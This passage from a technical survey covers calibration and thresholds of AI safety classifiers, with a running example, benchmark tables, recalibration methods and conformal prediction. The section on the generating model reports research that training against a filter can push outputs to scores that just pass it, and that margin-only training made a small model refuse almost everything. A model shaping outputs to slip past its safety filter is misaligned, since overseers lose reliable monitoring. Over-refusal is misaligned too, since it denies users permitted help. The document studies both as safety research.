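A thin band can still contain many errors. In the example, the band holds 1.3% of outputs but 460 of the 1,060 errors, or 43%. These are 80 misses between 0.3 and 0.5 and 380 false alarms between 0.5 and 0.7. Decisions in the band are wrong 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% elsewhere, so it is a good place to look for errors, though the other 600 are among the 98,700 outputs outside it.

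The errors outside the band include 100 of the 180 misses, all with scores below 0.3. Half of these 100 misses score below 0.1, where only one output in 1,900 is harmful. A wider band, from 0.1 to 0.9, would contain 4,200 outputs but still leave out 350 errors, a third of the total.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures these distant errors directly with an overconfident error rate, the share of texts that a guard misclassifies with confidence above 90%. These are harmful texts that score below 0.1 and benign texts that score above 0.9. The rate in the example is 0.35%. In the paper's tests, Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers but had a high rate of such errors. Calculating the rate requires labels, so an operator cannot get it from the scores alone.

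In an extreme case, the reasoning guard that Na used for comparison put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so a band around 0.5 could hold at most 0.2% of them. Yet its F1 on harmful responses was only about 77 out of 100, which implies many errors. Gemma-3-it 27B probably also gave few intermediate scores, since changing the threshold barely affected its results in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, but it tended to flag too much.

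Multiplying every log-odds value in the example by five reduces the number of outputs in the band without changing any decisions. Each score stays on the same side of 0.5, so the classifier makes the same 1,060 errors. But the band from 0.3 to 0.7 now holds only the outputs that used to score between about 0.46 and 0.54, so its count falls from 1,300 to about 275. The share of outputs in a fixed band is therefore a poor basis for comparing two classifiers. A band based on instability is fairer, because the multiplication also makes each score move five times as far on the log-odds scale when the instructions change.

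### The generating model's part in the density

The density of outputs near the threshold depends on the model that writes them as well as on the classifier. Ball and Haupt scored the outputs of four models with the same classifier, Llama Guard 2. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, 20% of the outputs of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 7% for Gemma-2-9B. On benign prompts, no model had more than 1% in that range. An operator therefore needs a new count when the generating model or the kinds of requests users make change, even if the classifier stays the same. Calibration can also change with the generating model.

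Training can also move outputs towards the threshold. Developers often train a model to avoid being filtered, and Ball and Haupt argue that this encourages outputs that only just pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) assumes that larger changes take more effort, so people who want a classifier to accept them move only as far as the threshold. Similarly, a model that loses reward only when the filter blocks its output gets no more reward for a score far below the threshold than for one just below it.

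The analogy is imperfect because a language model's outputs vary between attempts. A model that aimed exactly at the threshold would often exceed it, so training should push scores somewhat below it. The analogy also fails if the penalty grows with the score, because a lower score then always brings more reward and the model has no incentive to stop just below the threshold. Ball and Haupt do not test their argument, since none of their models was rewarded for avoiding the filter.

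An operator can test for such a pile-up by checking whether the density drops suddenly at the threshold. The example has 800 outputs just below the threshold and 500 just above it, but this is not evidence of a pile-up, because the counts fall steadily from 2,500 in the next lower range. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) describes a test that estimates the density separately on each side and checks whether the two values differ by more than chance would explain. An ordinary kernel estimate would average across the threshold and blur the drop. Economists use such tests to check whether people have manipulated a measure that decides who qualifies for a programme. The test could miss outputs that gather a little way below the threshold, so comparing histograms from before and after training is also useful.

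### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generating model to keep away from the threshold. It rests on their theorem that the filtered system has its lowest value there. The proof is short. Let U₀(t) be the value of passing an output with score t, which never rises with the score, and U₁(t) the value of blocking it, which never falls. The two are equal at the threshold τ, so for any lower score t:

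U₁(t) ≤ U₁(τ) = U₀(τ) ≤ U₀(t)

Passing an output is therefore the better choice when its score is below the threshold, and the value of passing it is at least as high as at the threshold. The same argument, reversed, applies to scores above the threshold.

The paper also gives three conditions under which U₁ never falls as the score rises. The probability of harm must never fall as the score rises. Blocking a harmful output must be worth at least as much as blocking a benign one. Among outputs that are equally harmful or benign, a higher score must not make blocking less valuable. Similar conditions apply to passing. The condition on the probability of harm is the most likely to fail, for instance if the classifier confidently gives low scores to a particular kind of harm.

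The running example meets that condition because the share of harmful outputs rises from row to row. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, which is in the range that suits a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the resulting penalties, where a false alarm counts as 1.

| Score | Average cost per output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.003 | 250 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.10 | 250 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.50 | 400 |
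| 0.5–0.7 | 0.76 | 380 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.38 | 300 |

The cost per output is highest next to the threshold, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem applies to single outputs, not to the total cost, more than half of which comes from outputs outside the band.

For each output, the training reward is:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, and |t − 0.5| is the margin. The margin term rewards clearly unsafe outputs as much as clearly safe ones, on the assumption that the filter will catch the unsafe ones. Ball and Haupt trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Gemma-2 model on 7,880 prompts, of which 4,000 were jailbreaks, 3,000 were ordinary instructions and 880 were harmful questions. They also trained versions with the margin as the only reward.

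GPT-4.1 then rated what reached the user for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and harmfulness, from 0 to 3. A blocked output got the lowest rating on both. The table shows the ratings before training and the change after it.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Change, both rewards | Change, margin only | Harmfulness before | Change, both rewards | Change, margin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | +0.13 | −0.73 | 0.27 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
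| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | −0.05 | +0.04 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, and the larger models stayed about as helpful as before. When the margin was its only reward, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, because a refusal is clearly safe and so has a large margin. Its helpfulness on benign prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Qwen2.5-7B also lost much of its helpfulness when the researchers replaced Llama Guard 2 with either of two smaller classifiers.

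It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the margin. Training on the helpfulness reward alone also made the three Qwen models less harmful, although Gemma's harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.11. Compared with training on that reward alone, adding the margin term clearly reduced harmfulness only for Gemma, and it made the smallest and largest Qwen models less helpful. But the margin alone worked about as well as the helpfulness reward alone for the two larger Qwen models, and better for Gemma. The choice of judge matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash also found less harm in all four models trained only on the margin, but it rated Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma as less helpful than before training.

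Another variant shows the danger of relying on the filter to catch clearly unsafe outputs. The variant rewarded high scores when the prompt was unsafe and low scores when it was safe. The filter blocked far more outputs, but harmfulness still rose for three of the four models because some harmful answers got through.

Ball and Haupt do not report the density at 0.5. The closest figure is the share of scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which on jailbreak prompts fell from 7–20% before training to at most 3% after. This confirms that training moved outputs away from the threshold, as the reward was designed to do, but not that they moved to the correct side. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the method could lead a model to produce more outputs on which the classifier is confident but wrong. The share of scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would then fall while the number of misses rose.

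## Checking whether scores match real frequencies of harm

An operator can count close decisions from the scores alone, but needs labels to tell how many decisions are wrong. To find out what a score of 0.6 means, the operator has to label a sample of outputs and check how often those scored near 0.6 are harmful. If the scores are calibrated, 60% of the outputs scored 0.6 are harmful. In the running example, only 24% of the outputs scored 0.5–0.7 are harmful. Published audits usually report an average over all scores, which can look excellent even when the scores near the threshold are badly wrong.

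### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram compares scores with real frequencies of harm over the whole range of scores. The operator sorts labelled outputs into bins by score and plots the share that are harmful in each bin against the bin's average score. Calibrated scores give points on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that the diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds, so it needs a histogram beside it.

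We can draw the diagram for the running example by assuming that the average score is 0.01 in the lowest row, 0.97 in the highest, and the midpoint of its score range in each other row.

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Share harmful | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 95,000 | 1% | 0.05% | 1 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 2,500 | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| 0.3–0.5 | 800 | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 500 | 60% | 24% | 36 |
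| 0.7–0.9 | 400 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 0.9–1 | 800 | 97% | 62.5% | 34.5 |

Every point lies below the diagonal. Weighted by the number of outputs, the average gap is only 2.2 points.

Studies of guard models usually work with confidence instead, which is the probability a model gives to the label it chose, so scores of 0.6 and 0.4 both count as 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

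ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of labelled outputs, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. With three bins, the example gives:

| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 1,300 | 60% | 64.6% | 4.6 |
| 70–90% | 2,900 | 80% | 91.4% | 11.4 |
| 90–100% | 95,800 | 98.98% | 99.63% | 0.65 |

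The ECE is 1.0%, far lower than most guard models achieve on benchmarks. It is this low partly because 96% of the outputs are in the top bin, where the classifier is almost always right.

Errors also cancel in the lowest confidence bin, which covers scores from 0.3 to 0.7. Outputs scored around 0.4 are benign 90% of the time, so 60% confidence in "safe" is too low. Outputs scored around 0.6 are harmful only 24% of the time, so 60% confidence in "unsafe" is far too high. Their combined accuracy is 64.6%, which looks close to 60%. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the same cancellation between different kinds of text that share a confidence level.

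Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the example, it is 36 points for scores and 11 for confidence. A huge bin of easy cases cannot lower this measure, but a bin with few outputs can produce a large gap by chance.

Chance also inflates ECE, because gaps in either direction count as positive. In a bin of ten outputs where both confidence and true accuracy are 80%, the measured gap would average about ten points. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) adds that the result depends on the number of bins and their boundaries. It also warns against evaluating a correction on the same bins used to fit it.

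### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. If p is an output's score, and y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a benign one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Both are proper scores, so a classifier gets the best expected result by giving the true probability of harm. Log loss penalises confident errors much more heavily. Before averaging, a harmful output scored 0.01 adds 0.98 to the Brier score and 4.6 to log loss. A score of 0.0001 raises these to 1.0 and 9.2.

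Log loss can reveal differences that ECE misses. *Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 guard models on seven benchmarks. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 had almost the same average ECE, at 12.6% and 12.7%, but their log losses were 0.50 and 1.69.

Proper scores also reflect how well a classifier separates harmful outputs from benign ones, which ECE does not measure. If every output in the example had a score of 0.01, the ECE would be zero because 1% of outputs are harmful, but the classifier would never flag anything. Its Brier score would be 0.0099, only slightly worse than the example classifier's 0.0091 (treating each output as if it had its row's average score). Replacing each score with the harm frequency of its row lowers the Brier score to 0.0055, which shows that the example classifier separates outputs fairly well but its scores don't match the real frequencies of harm. Any sensible classifier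 has a small Brier score when harm is this rare, so comparing it with the Brier score of a constant prediction is more informative than the value alone.

### Calibration near the threshold and in each class

To check calibration where decisions are close, an operator should label outputs from the band and report each side of the threshold separately. A random sample of 10,000 outputs from all traffic would include only about 130 from the band, so it is better to sample the band directly, drawing, say, 200 outputs at random from each side. In the example, this would give harm frequencies of about 10% ± 4 points below the threshold and 24% ± 6 points above it. The average scores there are 40% and 60%, so 400 labels are enough to show that the scores are much too high.

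*Local Calibration* (2021) proposes a finer measure of calibration error around a single prediction. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over other cases, giving more weight to those that are similar in both content and confidence. This can expose errors that cancel out within a confidence band. The weights must fall slowly enough with distance to include sufficient labelled cases, but quickly enough that the result doesn't revert to the ordinary average.

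Overall ECE is also a poor measure of calibration on harmful outputs when they are rare. In the example, the ECE is about 3.5% for harmful outputs, 1.1% for benign ones, and 1.0% overall. The overall figure is close to the benign one, and it can be lower than both because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would not score zero on these separate ECE figures. Of the outputs it scored 0.7, 30% would be benign, but it would flag them all as harmful with 70% confidence, so its accuracy on the benign ones would be 0%. A high ECE in one class, or on a benchmark that contains only one class, therefore mostly shows which kind of error is common. For example, on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 65% for the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, which flagged 72% of the prompts.

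### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard models' calibration, testing nine models on twelve benchmarks. The models' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. In a presentation of the work, Liu and colleagues count an ECE above 10% as poor, and every model's average exceeded that threshold.

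Six of the nine models tended to be overconfident, with confidences bunched above 90%. Guo and colleagues offer a likely explanation from their work on earlier neural networks. Once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the log loss by making the network more confident. In the Llama Guard family, much of the misplaced confidence was in "safe" verdicts. Llama Guard 3, for example, missed 35.6% of the harmful responses in one test set but flagged only 3.5% of the benign ones.

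Calibration was worst on jailbreak prompts. For the six models that classify both prompts and responses, ECE averaged 51% on these prompts and 20% on the responses to them. Even the lowest ECE on the prompts, WildGuard's, was 34.9%, despite an F1 of 92.8%.

Overconfidence cannot fully explain those two figures. An F1 of 92.8% means at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the share of wrong verdicts. Either WildGuard had too little confidence in many correct verdicts, or the verdicts used to calculate F1 did not always match the probabilities used to calculate ECE. The large difference between prompts and responses is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

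Calibration also changed with the model that wrote the responses. The classifier HarmBench-Mistral had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. Each generating model supplied only 33 to 69 responses, which Liu and colleagues divided among 15 bins, so some of this variation is chance. But Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, a range too wide for chance alone to explain. Most guards had an ECE near zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models gave clear refusals that were easy to classify. An operator who changes the generating model should therefore check calibration again.

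Part of the problem is that some guards react to the prompt when they should classify the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts but 16.4% after unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that moving 250 safe responses from safe prompts to unsafe ones raised the share that Qwen3Guard labelled "unsafe" by 42 percentage points. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses.

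Newer guards are still poorly calibrated. Of the 13 models in *Safety Reconstructed*, 11 had an average ECE above 10%. The paper's own LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average, 8.75%. It compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" instead of predicting a label directly. A model's ECE can also vary widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5%, but its ECE was 2.5% on one set of responses and 26.6% on another.

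### Safety-Flag

Hu tested general-purpose models and guard models on the same benchmark, Safety-Flag. It contains about 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. The items include jailbreak prompts, descriptions of immoral acts, hateful statements without slurs and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Hu converted the original labels to "flag" or "do not flag" and had two other language models relabel 150 items as a check. Agreement was high overall but only moderate for items from the Aegis benchmark.

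| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

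Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Their ECE for each class follows the same pattern. All six models were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but only 74% accuracy. Their log losses ranged from 0.73 to 2.44, all worse than the 0.69 they would get by scoring every item 0.5.

Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran at reduced precision on some benchmarks. Among the other five models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate. An operator who chose the model with the lowest ECE or the lowest log loss would get one that misses more than half of the harmful content. OLMo-2-7B was right on only 68% of items, but it was less confident than the others, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy was small.

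Token probabilities ranked errors best, but the confidence that models stated in words had a lower ECE for all six models. For OLMo-2-7B, the ECE was 4.0% for stated confidence and 12.7% for token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found instead that stated confidence is much too high, which suggests that the result depends on the models and the task.

Hu also tested four guard models, excluding the moral judgment benchmark because guard models aren't designed for that task. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. On benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, their ECE averaged 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. But ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. Some of ShieldGemma's misses occurred because its policy covers only four types of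 harm.

### Temperature scaling

Recalibration converts scores into better estimates of the probability of harm, without retraining the classifier. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. For example, a temperature of 9 reduces the log-odds of a 0.9999 score from 9.21 to 1.02, which gives a new score of 0.74. The operator chooses the temperature that minimises log loss on a set of labelled outputs.

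Hu fitted a temperature for each model on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half and repeated this 20 times. The last two columns of the table give the error rate on all items and the rate that remains after people review the least confident half.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
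| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Sending the least confident half of items to human reviewers lowered the average error rate on the remaining items from 26% to 15%, while reviewing a random half would have left it at 26%. OLMo-2-7B gained the least from review, despite its low ECE. Temperature scaling would not have increased that gain, because it does not change which items are least confident.

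These improvements in ECE depend on labelled data that resembles the data the classifier will score. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied them to the other benchmarks. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and the ECE of MD-Judge, a response classifier, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. On one set of prompts, using a hundred examples from a matching source reduced Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 19.9%, compared with 26.0% using XSTest. Na's guard, which gives a label without reasoning first, started with an ECE of 4.3%, and a single temperature lowered it to 1.5%.

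A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so temperature scaling cannot correct a classifier that leans towards one label. This is probably why Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 11.8%. In the running example, scores of 0.5–0.7 should fall to about 24%, but no temperature can move them below 50%. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another.

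### Isotonic regression and contextual calibration

Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the correction, that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. It orders groups of outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency of harm falls as the score rises. Suppose 12 of 100 labelled outputs are harmful in one group and 5 of 50 in the next group up. The frequency falls from 12% to 10%, so the method merges the groups and gives all 150 outputs a probability of 17/150, or 11.3%. In the running example, the frequencies already rise from row to row, so isotonic regression on the six rows would leave them unchanged. The method can make corrections that temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot, but it needs more labels, and with few of them it will fit steps that are due to chance.

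Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The operator gives the classifier an empty text, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. For every other text, the operator divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the empty text, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as subtracting the empty text's log-odds from the log-odds of every score.

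The correction can greatly lower the score at which a guard labels a prompt "unsafe". In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so after the correction it would label a prompt "unsafe" whenever the original unsafe score was above 0.011. This reduces calibration error on benchmarks full of harmful prompts but increases it elsewhere. For example, the model's ECE fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on a benchmark with only harmful prompts but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, but two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain no safe prompts, which favours the method. On responses, it raised the average ECE of seven of the nine guards.

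Batch calibration replaces the prediction for the empty text with the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. It works badly when one label is much more common than the other, because it treats a real difference in frequency as bias. In the running example, the average score is 0.032, so the corrected classifier would flag everything that originally scored above 0.032. That includes all 5,000 outputs with scores of 0.1 or more, of which only 950 are harmful.

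### What recalibration does to decisions

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling (with a positive multiplier) and contextual calibration keep scores in the same order, so measures of ranking such as AUROC do not change. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, but it can turn different scores into ties. If the operator applies the same correction to the threshold, decisions also stay the same unless scores on opposite sides of it become tied. Recalibration by itself therefore cannot reduce both misses and false alarms.

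Calibration can help an operator choose the threshold. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, flagging an output is worthwhile when its probability of harm is at least 1/(1 + r). If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The example classifier's decisions already suit an operator with that threshold, even though its scores are far too high.

Recalibrating the scores but leaving the threshold at 0.5 would make the decisions worse. If each output's new score is the harm frequency of its row, the software would flag only the outputs in the top two rows, as if the original threshold had been 0.7. With each miss counted as five false alarms, the weighted error total would rise from 1,780 to 2,000. Moving the threshold to 0.17 would restore the original decisions.

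*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that miscalibration causes a loss only where it changes a decision, and that this loss grows with the distance between the true harm frequency and the ideal threshold. If harm never becomes less frequent as the score rises, moving the threshold removes this loss just as well as recalibrating. Both require the same knowledge of how scores relate to harm. Guaranteeing an error rate at the chosen threshold requires an additional method, such as conformal prediction.

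Recalibration also cannot separate different kinds of text that have the same score. Suppose the 500 outputs scored 0.5–0.7 consist of 300 programming answers, 6 of them harmful, and 200 other outputs, 114 of them harmful. The harm frequencies are 2% and 57%, but a correction based only on the score gives every output a 24% probability of harm. With a threshold of 17%, the software flags all 500. Passing the programming answers would avoid 294 false alarms but miss 6 harmful outputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variation that causes such errors grouping loss. They recommend multicalibration, which calibrates scores within many overlapping groups, as an alternative that takes fewer resources than retraining.

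### Correcting for prevalence

A score calibrated on a benchmark is usually too high for real traffic, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) compares this to diagnosis during an outbreak, when the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease because more people have it.

Bayes' theorem gives the correction. If π₀ is the prevalence in the data used for calibration and π is the prevalence in real traffic:

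new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Suppose half of the benchmark was harmful and 1% of traffic is harmful. On the benchmark, a score of 0.99 means the odds of harm are 99 to 1. The prevalence odds are 1 to 1 on the benchmark and 1 to 99 in traffic, so the odds for the same score in traffic are 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the output is as likely to be benign as harmful.

| Score calibrated at 50% prevalence | Probability of harm at 10% prevalence | Probability of harm at 1% prevalence |
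|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% |

Going from 50% to 1% prevalence subtracts 4.60 from every score on the log-odds scale. This keeps the outputs in the same order but changes the right threshold. For an operator who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm, the 17% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.95 on the benchmark's scale. A benchmark score of 0.5 would be the right threshold only if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

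Prevalence can reverse the direction of miscalibration. In the running example, scores of 0.5–0.7 are too high because only 24% of those outputs are harmful. That range holds 12% of all harmful outputs and 0.38% of all benign ones. In a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign outputs, drawn at random from the same traffic, 97% of the outputs in that range would be harmful, so the same scores would look too low. Isotonic regression on that benchmark would raise them to 97%. An operator who recalibrates on balanced data should therefore correct for prevalence afterwards, which brings the 97% back to 24%.

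Prevalence has just as large an effect on the share of flags that are correct. On the balanced items in Safety-Flag, about 82% of OLMo-2-7B's flags were correct. At 1% prevalence, the same error rates would produce about 460 correct flags and 9,700 false alarms in every 100,000 outputs, so fewer than 5% of flags would be correct.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign text change. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and distinguishes it from changes in the texts themselves. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that it often arises when developers add extra examples of a rare class to training data, and that Bayes' rule can then correct the probabilities without a new model. But a safety benchmark usually differs from traffic in more than its proportions. Its harmful items may be mostly jailbreaks,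 and its benign items may be chosen to sound dangerous. The corrected probabilities are a first estimate that can be checked against labels for texts in the band.

The operator also needs to know the prevalence of harm in traffic. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested a method that estimates prevalence without labels. The method starts with a guess, corrects every score for it, averages the corrected scores to get a new guess and repeats. The paper applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, after changing the class frequencies in five datasets. ECE fell by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated, with no clear effect on the other three. Recalibration with labelled data reduced ECE much further.

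Those changes in class frequencies were moderate compared with a fall from 50% to 1%. Errors in the scores also matter more when harm is rare, because small overestimates on the many benign outputs add up. In the running example, the average score is 3.2%, more than three times the true prevalence, and more than a quarter of that average comes from benign outputs that score below 0.1.

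## Using conformal prediction to mark the outputs left undecided

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate at a threshold, under one main assumption about the data, whereas recalibration only estimates how likely harm is at each score. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same way whether or not they are calibrated.

### Ranking an output against known benign ones

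The operator first collects n outputs that people have confirmed as benign and that played no part in training the classifier. For a new output with score s, the conformal p-value is:

p = (1 + number of benign examples that score s or higher) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that benign outputs rarely score as high as this one. The p-value is not the probability that the output is benign. The software flags the output if p is at most α, a limit the operator chooses.

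Suppose nine benign examples score 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. A new output that scores 0.90 is above all of them, so its p-value is 1/10. An output that scores 0.45 is below two of them, so its p-value is 3/10.

The false-alarm rate stays at or below α because a new benign output from the same traffic as the nine examples is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. With α = 0.2, the software flags it only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens 20% of the time. Ties make a flag less likely, because the formula counts an equal score as a higher one.

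This argument works for scores with any distribution, but it requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the examples and the new output is equally likely. A random sample from unchanging traffic meets this condition.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so α = 0.01 requires at least 99 benign examples. With 98, the smallest p-value is 1/99, just above 1%, so the software could never flag anything. Benign examples are easy to find, but the next step needs harmful ones too. At 1% prevalence, an operator would have to label about 9,900 random outputs to find 99 harmful ones.

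### One label, both or neither

The p-value against known harmful outputs is based instead on the number of harmful examples that score s or lower. Suppose there are also nine harmful examples, with scores of 0.15, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. An output keeps each label whose p-value is above α.

| New score | Benign p-value | Harmful p-value | Labels at α = 0.2 | Labels at α = 0.4 |
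|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | benign | benign |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 | both | neither |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.7 | harmful | harmful |

The output that scores 0.45 is typical enough of each class to keep both labels at α = 0.2. Raising α to 0.4 removes both labels from the same output.

With a single score, "neither" is a poor test of whether an output is unlike anything in the calibration data, although users of conformal prediction often treat it as one. An output loses both labels only if it scores too high for a benign output and too low for a harmful one, so "neither" always means that the score falls in a gap in the middle of the scale. A strange output that scores 0.02 will keep the label "benign". For the same reason, one pair of limits can produce "both" or "neither" but never a mixture of the two. To find unfamiliar outputs, the operator needs a second score that measures how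 much an output differs from the examples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply the same ranking method to such scores. If "neither" appears with an ordinary safety score, the operator can usually use a lower α. Sadinle and colleagues recommend lowering the cut-offs gradually until the gap closes, which can reveal further ambiguous cases inside it.

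The operator can permit a different error rate for each class. In the running example, suppose the operator permits errors on 10% of harmful outputs and about 0.5% of benign ones, and has enough examples to place the cut-offs accurately.

| Score | Labels kept | Outputs | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | benign | 97,500 | 100 | 97,400 |
| 0.3–0.7 | both | 1,300 | 200 | 1,100 |
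| 0.7 and above | harmful | 1,200 | 700 | 500 |

These limits happen to select the same outputs as the band from 0.3 to 0.7, but the uncertain region now has stated error rates. Lowering the permitted error on harmful outputs to 5% moves the lower edge to 0.1 and expands the region to 3,800 outputs. At 1%, the edge would fall among the 95,000 outputs in the bottom row, and the region could become too large to review.

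The stated error rates are fractions of each true class, not of the outputs given each label. Only 0.5% of benign outputs get the single label "harmful", but they make up 500 of the 1,200 outputs with that label, or 42%. An operator who reads α as the chance that a flag is wrong will greatly underestimate that chance.

### Why each class needs its own limit

Conformal prediction can also use one cut-off for both classes, but it then guarantees only the total error rate. That guarantee is nearly useless when harm is rare. In the running example, labelling every output "benign" would give a total error rate of 1% and miss every harmful output.

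*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) measured the problem on 15 datasets of tabular records, such as card payments and sensor readings from trucks. The permitted error was 10%, so the label sets should have contained the correct label at least 90% of the time. With one cut-off for both classes, the sets contained it for only 30.5% of cases in the rarer class, on average. A separate cut-off for each class raised this to 92.2%, but the share of cases with both labels or neither rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. In the truck data, where 1.7% of records were failures, separate cut-offs raised coverage of failures from below 1% to about 90% under some models. None of the data was text, but the problem comes from the imbalance between classes, so a safety classifier would have it too.

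### Conformal risk control

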